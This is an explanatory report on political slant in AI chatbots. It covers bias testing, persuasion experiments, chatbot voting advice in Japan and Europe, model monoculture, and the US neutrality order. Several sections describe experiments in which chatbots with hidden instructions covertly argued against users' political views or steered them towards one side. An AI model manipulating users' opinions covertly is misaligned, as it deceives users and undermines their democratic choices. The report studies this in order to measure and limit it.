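| Removes neither | 940 |
| Removes only the right-wing post | 30 |
| Removes only the left-wing post | 10 |

The model removes 50 right-wing posts (5%) and 30 left-wing ones (3%). Only the 40 pairs in which it removes one post and keeps the other are evidence of slant. It removes the right-wing post in 30 of these pairs and the left-wing post in 10. A model with no slant should split them roughly 20–20, and would produce a split as uneven as 30–10 less than once in 400 tests. Unlike the gap in live traffic, this gap can't come from one side behaving worse.

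Matching also reduces the number of posts needed. For a four-in-five chance of detecting this gap, the service would need about 780 pairs, compared with about 1,540 unrelated posts from each side. The service should also include some pairs that differ only in a harmless detail, such as the name of a town. If decisions within these pairs differ almost as often as within the political pairs, many of the political differences are probably noise too, although noise alone wouldn't favour one side.

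To test summaries for slant, the builder can write two short articles of equal length about an invented dispute, one from each side, with five important facts in each. The builder can then count how many facts from each article appear in the summary, which doesn't require a political classifier. The builder should then swap the parties' roles and repeat the test, in case one set of facts was more newsworthy.

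Tone is harder to count. A builder could score it with the judge model and five-point scale that Phan and colleagues used in training. The builder would need to write a left-slanted and a right-slanted sample for each dispute and have people check that the two are equally strong. Scoring the source articles with the same judge would show whether its scores lean to one side.

Testing a grading product for political slant requires two kinds of paired inputs. In the first, the essay stays the same and the description of its author changes. In the second, two essays argue opposite sides of a question, and teachers have already given them the same mark. A model could pass the first test by ignoring the author and still fail the second by preferring one side's arguments.

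All these tests should use the product's real system prompt, including any persona, and be run in every language the product supports. In the Swiss study, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 98% of the referendums, but Mistral's model did so on only 50%. A product built on Mistral's model could pass a test in German and still treat the two sides differently in French.

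## What a slanted chatbot does to its users' opinions

A slant that shows up in matched tests may not change anyone's opinions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* by giving people a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

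### Eight weeks with a covertly slanted chatbot

The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The stealth group used a custom-built chatbot that opposed each person's existing view on the policy, but only when the conversation reached the topic naturally. The control group used an unmodified chatbot. The open-persuasion group also used an unmodified chatbot, and then had one conversation plainly meant to change their minds.

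Stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about 11 times as much. The figures of 1 and 21 points are for the same effects on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The elevenfold ratio is safer to quote than the ratio of those two figures because the 1 is rounded.

The small effect is also uncertain. If the three groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison of two group averages would have a margin of error of roughly ±0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's initial opinions could cut that to about ±0.05, if those opinions predicted the later ones well (a correlation of 0.8). Even this narrower range includes zero and effects up to about two and a half times the estimate, but nothing close to 0.36, so the main contrast holds.

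How to interpret the 0.034 shift depends on how often the policy came up. The figure appears to be an average over everyone in the stealth group, including anyone who never mentioned the policy and so never saw the slant. If only one person in ten raised it, the shift among those who did would be 0.34, nearly as large as the effect of open persuasion. If everyone raised it, the covert arguments had little effect. In either case, a general assistant that mostly helps with recipes and emails would have little influence. But a voter guide's conversations are all about politics, so the 1-point figure could be far too low for it.

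Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an openly persuasive conversation. This is a good argument about everyday use, but it is weaker for people who ask a chatbot for advice before an election, since they start the political conversation themselves.

### Larger effects in short tasks

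*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found clear effects after only a few messages. In the study, 299 American Republicans and Democrats talked to GPT-3.5-turbo, with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants were not told that the model might be biased.

In one task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover funds among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They submitted a first version, read the model's feedback, exchanged at least three messages with it and then made a final decision. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 points more. The 95% interval for the Democrats' education cut ran from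 2.4 to 9.0 points, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

The other task was about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Most people began by asking the model what the topic was. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who talked to the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift compared with those who talked to the neutral one. The liberal model roughly halved those odds among Republicans.

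Writing assistants can influence people's opinions without any conversation about politics. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) found that people's opinions about social media shifted after they wrote with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The researchers thought the shift was probably temporary and no larger than those advertising ordinarily causes. Fisher and colleagues report that some studies of autocomplete suggestions have found an influence and others have not.

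### Why a short task can move people more

The biggest difference between the short experiments and the eight-week one is exposure. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses an older distinction from political science between receiving a message and accepting it. Short experiments guarantee that people receive the message. In the budget task, every participant got political feedback, and 48% asked for the model's opinion. In the eight-week experiment, people received a covert argument only if they happened to discuss the policy.

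Short tasks also inflate the effect by measuring it immediately. Fisher's team measured opinions straight after the conversation, before people had time to forget the arguments or hear the other side. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a set of British experiments, found that 36–42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. If the 21-point shift faded at the same rate, 8 or 9 points would be left after a month. That is still much more than 1 point, so timing explains only part of the gap.

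People are easier to move on issues they know less about. In an experiment with American voters, a six-minute conversation with a chatbot that backed the other candidate moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris and Harris supporters more than two points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian magazine. PsyPost reports a shift of nearly 15 points among people who were sceptical of a less partisan ballot measure. This is a concern for the charity with the ballot app, because its users may never have heard of a measure before they ask about it. But unfamiliarity can't explain everything in Fisher's experiment, because the budget task was about ordinary subjects like schools and policing.

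Telling people that a chatbot is biased or is trying to persuade them can make it less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT, and a short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found in a study of 1,500 British adults that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent also reduced its effect. In Fisher's experiment, however, participants who recognised the bias changed their opinions about as much as those who didn't. That comparison is less reliable, because the researchers didn't choose at random who would recognise the bias.

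Whatever effect noticing has, it can't explain why the stealth chatbot had so little effect. Secrecy should have helped it, yet the open conversation was far more effective. Warnings also have a drawback. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT was correcting a false belief, so the people who distrusted it more were also less likely to learn that they were wrong.

### Persuasion on purpose and slant by accident

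Models are very good at persuasion when instructed to persuade. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with champion debaters, professional canvassers and others across 18,978 conversations. The models were more persuasive even when the experts chose the issue and prepared in advance. The models' advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match a model that had to write at human speed and length.

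A model's ability to persuade is separate from its slant. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on issues and positions from both parties. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. A builder worried about influence therefore can't just pick the model with the mildest political answers, because a fairly balanced model may be the most persuasive once a system prompt tells it to argue for one side.

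Most builders don't tell their chatbot to take a side, and there is much less direct evidence about what happens then. The best comes from *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first measured the positions of 43 models by asking them to vote on bills, court cases and survey questions. Many models looked moderate overall only because strongly liberal positions on some topics offset strongly conservative ones on others. The researchers then had American voters discuss a policy issue with a model, which was instructed to argue one side in some conversations but not in others.

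On average, voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's measured position. This whole average came from conversations in which the model was instructed to argue one side, which moved opinion over 10 points more than conversations without such instructions. When the models had no instructions to persuade, the researchers detected no effect from ordinary slant, and they could rule out the smallest effect they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

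The result may mean that people resist a mild slant, or that the conversations contained hardly any. The measured positions came from prompts such as one telling the model to pretend to be a member of the House of Representatives and vote yay, nay or abstain. A model that votes with the left when prompted this way may still explain both sides to a curious voter, as many models did in earlier tests. The result is reassuring about a single conversation with an ordinary model, but it doesn't cover months of use.

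The eight-week experiment doesn't fill that gap. If the unmodified chatbot leaned left, for example, the control group would have been exposed to that lean for all eight weeks, so comparing it with the stealth group would not reveal the lean's effect. The Princeton audit doesn't fill the gap either. It found that ChatGPT's memory tilts answers slightly towards the user's party, but Tameez and colleagues measured the chatbot's answers, not users' opinions.

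There is one hint that a supposedly neutral model can shift people's opinions. In Fisher's experiment, the neutral model moved both Republicans and Democrats towards the liberal side on multifamily housing and the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against wildlife trafficking. The liberal model had no further effect. But people may like a wildlife law more once they learn what it does. A comparison group that read a plain encyclopedia entry would have helped separate the effect of information from that of slant.

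A better test of ordinary slant would randomly assign people to use one of two providers' unmodified models, whose answers clearly differ, for several months. By the usual rule of thumb, reliably detecting a 1-percentage-point difference on a yes-or-no question would require about 16 × 0.5² ÷ 0.01², or 40,000 people per group. Using their earlier opinions as a baseline might reduce that to about 14,000.

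### How many people ask chatbots about elections

In 2026, between 8% and 40% of the roughly 270 million American adults had used AI for election information, depending on the survey. That is between about 22 million and 108 million people. Tameez takes the lower percentage from the Pew Research Center and the higher one from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, and attributes the difference to how the survey questions were asked.

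A gap this wide is plausible if the questions cover different activities. Someone who once asked a chatbot when the polls close might say yes to a broad question about election information and no to a narrower one about following the campaign. Timing could also contribute, since Pew published its report in June, more than four months before the vote. The broad figure is probably a better estimate of how many people could receive a wrong polling date, while the narrow one may be closer to the number who discuss topics that a slant could affect.

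Both figures may leave out people who read AI summaries above search results but don't think of this as using AI. In an earlier Pew survey, 65% of Americans said they saw such summaries at least sometimes, though the question wasn't limited to elections. A summary is likely to influence people less than a conversation does. In the British experiments, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive.

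### One point across an electorate

Suppose one model shifts its users' votes in a referendum by 1 percentage point toward one side. Each person who switches takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the gap between the sides changes by 2 percentage points among those users.

| Voters who use the model | Number who switch | Change in each side's share | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
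| One tenth (1 million) | 10,000 | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| Half (5 million) | 50,000 | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |

If the result would otherwise have been 50.4% to 49.6%, the model would reverse it if half the voters used it, but not if a tenth did. These numbers shouldn't be reduced further by counting only users who ask about politics, because the 1-point figure already seems to include people who never raised the topic.

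Several assumptions make the table an upper estimate. The stealth chatbot argued against every user's view, whereas a model with a fixed slant agrees with some of its users from the start. If half already support its side, only the other half can switch, which halves the effects in the table. The chatbot also had instructions to change people's minds, which an ordinary model lacks. Finally, people who change their opinion may not change how they vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI could change political behaviour, but their effects on attitudes did not correlate with their effects on behaviour.

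Other assumptions could make the table's estimates too low. The experiment covered one policy for eight weeks, while a model's slant may affect many issues for years. People probably ask more political questions just before an election, and may care less about a referendum topic than about an economic policy they already have a view on. The margin of error also matters, since an effect two and a half times as large would change each side's share by 1.25 points if half the electorate used the model.

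Results from open persuasion can be misleading in this calculation. If half the electorate used the model, an effect of 21 points instead of 1 would give an overall change of 10.5 points, but only if every user had a persuasive conversation about the referendum and none of the effect wore off before the vote. Slants from competing models might also partly cancel out, which can't happen if everyone uses the same one.

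Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. That is a reasonable objection to predictions of 10-point swings, but it is weak evidence against a half-point shift, because an ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points and would not detect one.

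## Whether using several models helps: voting advice in Japan

In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) describe a case where using several providers' models would have done little to cancel out the models' political slants. They asked five models from three companies which party simulated voters should choose in Japan's general election of February 2026. When a voter had left-leaning views on defence, the constitution or political donations, models from all three companies often named the Japanese Communist Party, even though other parties held the same views.

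### 36,300 simulated voters

The prime minister had called the election at short notice, and voters had 13 days of campaigning to compare eleven parties. Japanese media reported that people were turning to chatbots for advice. Miyazaki and Hall studied the part of the election in which people vote for a party rather than a candidate. From 2 to 8 February, they sent prompts in Japanese to OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. All could search the web, and one version of Grok could also search X. The two versions of Grok share an underlying model, so the study covers four models.

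Each prompt listed the parties, gave the voter's gender, region and type of area (urban or rural), and asked for one party. Most prompts also named one of 12 issues as the voter's most important and gave a left-leaning or right-leaning opinion on it in a sentence or two. The rest gave no opinion. Each model received 1,100 prompts per day.

The voter's opinion mattered far more than anything else. The models recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) to women 0.5 to 7 percentage points less often than to men, while support for amending the constitution raised the LDP's share of recommendations by 50 to 68 points. The table shows roughly how often each model named the Communists. Each figure adds the published effect of an opinion to the model's share when the voter gave no opinion.

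| Voter's opinion | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok (web) | Grok (web and X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | <1% | 7% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Ban corporate donations | 34% | 92% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| Keep the constitution's peace clause | 55% | 73% | 39% | 99% | 98% |
| Move away from nuclear power | 75% | 35% | 33% | 92% | 67% |
| Cooperate with China | 1% | 68% | 43% | 1% | 1% |
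| Accept more foreign workers | 1% | <1% | 7% | <1% | 0% |
| Average of all 12 left-leaning opinions | 29% | 60% | 50% | 61% | 59% |

Testing only with voters who gave no opinions would have missed the pattern. For those voters, GPT-4o Mini and both versions of Grok named the LDP in 41–50% of replies, while GPT-5 Mini and Gemini refused to choose in more than half of theirs.

The Communists, the Social Democratic Party and the small left-wing party Reiwa Shinsengumi all want to keep the peace clause. Recommending the Communists to a voter who agrees is not a mistake in itself, but a voter who hears only about them doesn't learn that the other two parties are also options.

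Some recommendations fitted the voter's opinion poorly. In a newspaper's questionnaire, the Communists were neutral about closer relations with China, while the Social Democrats and the centre-right party Innovation were in favour. GPT-5 Mini recommended the LDP to about 77% of voters who wanted more foreign workers, although the LDP was neutral on the question and the Communists leaned in favour. The prompt argued that labour shortages were bankrupting companies, so the model may have responded more to the pro-business argument than to the policy.

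### Was the party's open website the cause?

Miyazaki and Hall trace the convergence to the information available to the models. The Communist Party leaves its website fully open to AI systems, while major Japanese news outlets block AI companies' web crawlers. The party's site was among the three most cited for GPT-5 Mini and both versions of Grok. It hosts a party newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, with news-style articles and signed editorials. In a separate test, models asked to sort 30 web addresses into news and public relations often labelled party pages as news. Miyazaki and Hall accept that this isn't clearly an error for *Akahata*.

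The study's supplementary tests don't fully support the claim by Stanford APARC, a research centre on the Asia-Pacific, that the results "are driven by which sources models can access". When Miyazaki and Hall repeated the experiment in March with web search turned off, the effect of left-leaning opinions weakened substantially in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini, but was as strong as before or slightly stronger in GPT-4o Mini and Grok.

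They also tested larger models, including one from a fourth company. A left-leaning opinion raised the Communists' share by 56 points in GPT-5.4 with search and 60 without it. The figures were 46 and 40 points for Grok 4.20, and 43 and 42 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each figure rests on only 48 left-leaning voters, so the small differences mean little, but effects this large without search need another explanation. (Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96 of 100 prompts when it couldn't search.)

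The citations don't fit the explanation well either. Party websites were the main source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's replies. National newspapers were the main source in 48% of replies from Grok's web-only version, yet it named the Communists as often as GPT-5 Mini did. This version of Grok cited the business newspaper Nikkei more than any other site, so the blocks can't have shut search tools out of the Japanese press altogether. Adding X to Grok's search made X its most cited source but changed no party's overall share by more than 2 percentage points, although the Communists' share on nuclear power fell from 92% to 67%.

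The party's open website may already have influenced the models during training, if its pages appeared in the data more often than newspaper articles did. Or the models may link each opinion to the party best known for it, which would also explain why right-leaning opinions on defence and the constitution led so reliably to the LDP. Removing the party's site from the search results and rerunning the prompts would show how much the site matters for models that search. A builder could correct a retrieval problem with better search sources, but these might do little about an association the model learned in training.

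### Similar tests in Denmark and the Netherlands

*Researchers*, a 2026 press release from the University of Copenhagen, describes tests in Denmark, which also has many parties. In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues gave statements from Danish voting-advice questionnaires to models that included ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The models' answers all placed them in the political centre or to the left of it. The researchers then built fictitious voters from real candidates' questionnaire answers and asked several chatbots to recommend parties to them.

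The recommendations did not simply follow the models' own positions. The chatbots recommended the far-left Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never gave the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice, though all three are established parties of the right or centre-right.

Popularity can't explain the difference, because the three neglected parties together won 23.5% of the vote and the three favoured ones 23.4%, according to Electoral Geography's *Denmark. Legislative Election 2026*. Vote shares aren't an exact standard here, since the fictitious voters were based on candidates rather than the electorate. But a chatbot that never puts Venstre first would give the wrong first recommendation even to a voter whose answers matched a Venstre candidate's.

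The Danish researchers tested what the models had learned in training, without giving them background information. Recommendations can therefore be uneven even when a chatbot doesn't consult party websites. Only some models left out the three parties, so a Danish voter who asked a second chatbot might have heard about a party that the first one never suggested.

The Dutch data protection authority found less variety in chatbots' voting advice before the Netherlands' October 2025 election. In more than half of its tests, chatbots suggested either the far-right Freedom Party or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch watchdog warns AI chatbots threaten election integrity*. Voters could choose from 15 parties, according to Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*. As in Japan, the chatbots mostly suggested one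 prominent party on each side, so a second chatbot that does the same is little help to a voter in the middle.

### What averaging can remove

The usual argument for combining models is that their errors cancel out. How far they do depends on how similar the errors are. Suppose each model gives a score on every question, and its error varies from one question to the next. If all the models' errors have the same variance, and any two models' errors have correlation r, the average of k models has an error variance of

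(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

times that of one model. To get this, add the k variances to the k × (k − 1) covariances, each of which is r times a variance, and divide by k².

| Number of models | r = 0 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

With five models and unrelated errors, the variance falls to 0.20 of its original value. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, it falls only to 0.68, which makes the typical error about 18% smaller. Adding more models hardly helps, because this fraction can never fall below the correlation, r.

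The last column uses a correlation from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to give probabilities for 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that asking all three is only slightly more informative than asking one.

The 0.77 correlation probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Two forecasters who say 50% every time have perfectly correlated errors, because both are 50 points too high when the event doesn't happen and 50 points too low when it does. Some of the correlation therefore comes from the events being hard to predict. The models are also old, and forecasting is a different task from explaining politics, so a builder should measure the correlation on the product's own questions.

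The formula also covers only the part of the error that varies. Suppose five models all lean left by an average of 0.3 on a scale from −1 to +1, and each model's score varies around that by a standard deviation of 0.2. (These numbers are invented.) If the variations are unrelated, averaging the five scores cuts the standard deviation to 0.09 but leaves the average at −0.3. The combined product would therefore lean left more consistently than any single model. If the scores follow a bell curve, a single model would score right of center on about 7% of questions, while the average of five would almost never do so.

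Earlier evidence suggests that providers train on similar text, which would make shared slants like this likely. Averaging works better when models lean in opposite directions. A product about immigration might benefit from combining Grok with a model that leans left on the subject, but the builder would have to test both models to find out.

### Random choice, majority vote or visible disagreement

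A builder with several models still has to decide what the user sees. The simplest method is to choose a model at random for each question. By the shares that The Decoder reports, a product that chose at random among the six models in the Washington Post's test would give left-only answers

(80 + 70 + 50 + 43 + 40 + 7) ÷ 6 = 48%

of the time. That is better than GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Arya, but worse than Claude, Grok and Gemini. A builder who has these figures and wants fewer one-sided answers should just use Gemini. Random choice makes more sense for a builder who can't tell which model is best, because it avoids the worst outcome. It also means that two people can ask the same question and get differently slanted answers, with nothing to tell them so.

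With majority vote, the product gives the answer most of the models choose. The Post's figures aren't enough to work out how often that answer would be left-only, because that depends on whether the models are one-sided on the same questions. If each model's one-sidedness were independent of the others', at least four of the six would give left-only answers on about 29% of questions. If all the more slanted models gave left-only answers wherever a less slanted one did, the figure would be 43%. Either would be an improvement on random choice.

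In Japan, taking a majority vote among the models would have made the concentration worse. The next table is based on one model from each company (GPT-5 Mini, Gemini and the web-only Grok) and on the assumption that, for any given voter opinion, random variation in one model's replies is independent of the others'.

| What the voter gets | Keep the peace clause | Ban corporate donations |
|---|---|---|
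| Communists named by one model chosen at random | 70% | 94% |
| Communists named by at least two of the three | 83% | 99% |
| Communists named by all three | 28% | 82% |

A majority vote increases the share of the most common answer if most of the models already favour it. For a voter who wants to keep the peace clause, it would raise the Communists' share from 70% to 83%. Majority voting is also hard to apply to written explanations, because the builder would need another model to merge them, and that model could introduce its own slant.

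Seeing all three models' answers is most useful to a voter when they disagree, because disagreement is a reason to look further. The last row shows that all three would name the Communists only 28% of the time on the peace clause. In the other 72% of cases, the voter would see at least one different party or a refusal. On corporate donations, 82% of voters would see three companies' models agree, and many would probably take that as confirmation, which can mislead them if the models share a slant.

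Several models can disagree about how to vote and still leave out parties backed by almost half of voters. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, a software company's product demonstration, six models discussed how they would vote in Denmark. Four chose the Social Democrats, one the Social Liberals and one the Moderates. None chose any of the other five parties on offer, which together won 45% of the vote in 2026. This was a single run, so it is weak evidence of how the models usually answer.

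Matching voters to parties by a fixed rule is a better option for a voting-advice product than adding models. The Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun had asked the parties for their positions on ten of the 12 issues. A builder could compare a voter's answers with the parties' answers to a questionnaire like this, list every party that matches, and use a model only to explain the positions. A voter who wanted to keep the peace clause would then see the Communists, the Social Democrats and Reiwa together. The builder would also not need to test several models and retest each one whenever its provider changes it.

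### The argument about algorithmic monoculture

The same question arises on a larger scale when many organisations rely on one algorithm. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Most of the theory on this concerns hiring.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes a result that Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in 2021. In the model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use its own way of ranking candidates or a more accurate one that both share. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever the other firm does, yet the two firms together hire better people if neither uses it.

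An invented example shows how this can happen. Only one of three candidates is good. A firm's own ranking puts the good candidate first 50% of the time, second 25% and last 25%. For the shared ranking, the figures are 55%, 25% and 20%, so it is more accurate.

If both firms use the shared ranking, they hire the top two candidates and miss the good one only when that person ranks last, so they succeed 80% of the time. If each firm uses its own ranking, the first firm misses the good candidate half the time. When that happens, the second firm judges the remaining two afresh and picks the good one 62.5% of the time. Together they succeed 50% + 0.5 × 62.5% = 81.25% of the time.

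| A firm's chance of hiring the good candidate | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Using its own ranking | 40.6% | 39.1% |
| Using the shared ranking | 44.4% | 40.0% |

In both columns, each firm gains by switching to the shared ranking. But when both switch, each gets 40.0% instead of 40.6%. The loss is small, and Hedden and Raghavan point out that the gap in the original result is also modest.

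Firms that use different systems can still make the same errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) cites 2022 evidence from Rishi Bommasani and colleagues that separate systems built on shared components can reject the same people. Shared data can have this effect when it leaves out a group. If one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to some unusual group, a random sample of 1,000 qualified applicants has no one from that group 37% of the time (0.999^1000). Every model trained on that sample may then reject the group's members. Cohen and colleagues show that rerunning the training can help when the errors come from randomness in the training process. When the data has a gap, only more data reliably fixes the problem.

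Hedden and Raghavan see no general reason to expect monoculture to exclude more people or to treat disadvantaged groups worse, though it may change who loses out. They reject critics' main worry, that a person whom one algorithm rejects will be rejected everywhere. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A runner-up at one firm can get the job at the next, because the top candidate has already taken a job. Even when firms use different algorithms, someone whom every firm ranks second can still end up without a job.

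They do accept the objection that several independent judgements contain more information than one. In their simulations, firms with separate algorithms hired better people than firms that shared an equally accurate one. Firms with separate algorithms also try a wider range of candidates, so good but unfamiliar ones are more likely to get a chance.

Hedden and Raghavan propose combining the algorithms. In the same simulations, a shared ranking that averaged all the firms' estimates did slightly better than separate rankings, because every decision drew on all the information. They concede that this may not be practical, since collecting every firm's data and rebuilding its judgements could cost more than the improvement is worth.

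### From hiring to political information

The reply to the exclusion objection depends on each candidate taking only one job, but a chatbot can recommend the Communists to any number of voters. A party that every chatbot overlooks therefore doesn't move up the list once the others have been recommended. Hedden and Raghavan's own example of film awards is a closer comparison. They accept that shared rankings would exclude more people there, because every jury can choose the same actor.

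They add that juries would have a reason to differ, because nobody would watch the same result repeatedly. Chatbot providers have less reason to differ. An employer eventually learns whether a new employee is good, and can gain by finding people its rivals missed. But a voter who gets poor advice may never learn that another party was a better match, so a provider gains little by correcting the advice.

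The information objection carries over well to factual questions, such as what a party's manifesto says about nuclear power, because models with unrelated errors are more likely to find the right answer together. It carries over less well to questions such as whether rents should be capped. If people disagree because they value different things, averaging their opinions can't bring a product closer to a correct answer. For such questions, the benefit of several models is that a reader may see an argument that one of them left out.

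The same distinction limits the case for a combined algorithm. In the hiring simulations, each firm's estimate was the candidate's true quality plus unrelated random error, so averaging the estimates brought the result closer to the truth. Language models may share a political slant, which would remain after averaging their answers.

Miyazaki and Hall found that when voters gave no opinion, every model recommended two parties, Sanseito and Team Mirai, less often than their election results would suggest. Models may have seen less text about newer parties, which would be the kind of gap Cohen and colleagues describe. If so, asking another company's model won't help, but giving the model every party's current manifesto might.

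One advantage of using a single model, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that a bias is easier to find and correct when every decision comes from one algorithm. A builder who uses one model in a voter guide can test it thoroughly and trace a bad answer to its source. A product that switches between five models needs five sets of tests, and a fault in one model could be hard to notice.

### How much agreement is too much?

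Models can agree for harmless reasons, so a high rate of agreement alone is not evidence of monoculture. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that a finding of monoculture depends heavily on how much agreement a researcher expects from independent models.

A common baseline for how often two models should agree uses only their accuracy. If two independent models are each right 80% of the time, they should both be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they should agree on 68%. But suppose both models always get the easy half of the questions right, and each is right on 60% of the hard half. Their overall accuracy is still 80%, but they now agree on all the easy questions and 52% of the hard ones, or 76% in total. Under the accuracy baseline, the extra 8 points would count as monoculture, even though neither model influences the other's errors.

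Jo and colleagues applied this idea to existing test results, including those of 72 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Once they accounted for the difficulty of each question, most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases agreement was slightly below the expected level.

That doesn't prove the models are independent, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. Jo and colleagues found little excess agreement when they analysed only OpenAI's models, but those models looked more alike as they added other companies' models. Shared errors are therefore hardest to detect when every model in the comparison has them. The researchers also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any amount of agreement.

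The Japanese results show how much the judgment that models agree too often depends on the baseline. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini and Grok would all name the Communists for about 28% of voters who want to keep the peace clause. All three would do so less than 0.1% of the time if each picked at random from the eleven parties, and about 4% of the time if each picked at random from the three that clearly share the voter's view. The agreement is excessive by either standard, but a researcher who thinks the Communists are the natural choice for such a voter would expect far more than 28%.

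Surveys of real voters could provide a more useful baseline. If most Japanese people who care most about the peace clause vote for the Communists, the models' answers may partly reflect a common view of the parties. If those people split fairly evenly among the three parties, the models are narrowing the choice. A builder could check this before paying for a second model. To measure whether another model would add anything, the builder should include models from as many countries and companies as possible.

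## The US neutrality rule and vendors' own tests

Most builders have to accept a provider's model as it is or choose another. The US government is a big enough customer to set conditions, and since July 2025 it has tried to buy only models it considers politically neutral. The contract clause that took effect in October 2026 is much milder than the presidential order behind it. But it still holds a contractor responsible for a product that runs on another company's model, and much of the contractor's evidence will come from tests the model's maker designed.

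### Two principles and a wide exception

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. The order allows federal agencies to buy only large language models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles".

The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis", to prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or conflicting.

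The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers to favour "ideological dogmas". The only dogma named is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into an LLM's outputs" unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

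The exception is broad and lets a model write a partisan speech for a user who asks for one. The order also instructs the White House budget office to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. Taken literally, these terms might let a company sell a model with openly conservative or socialist instructions if it showed them to users, although the demand for a "nonpartisan" tool suggests they would not.

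The word "intentionally" narrows the ban further. Most models lean left, and the best-supported explanation is that their training text does too. A developer that aims for balance but ends up with a left-leaning model this way has not intentionally encoded a judgement. The ban better fits deliberate changes, such as xAI's July 2025 instructions to Grok about "politically incorrect" claims.

If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and failed to fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor pays the cost of removing the model. The order does not cover models sold to the public.

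### What agencies have to ask for

The budget office issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), in December 2025. The memo repeats both principles but leaves out the reference to DEI. It applies to every language model an agency buys, except in national security systems, where it only encourages compliance. It expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

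Agencies must request four things from every vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which describes how the developer trained and tested the model
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

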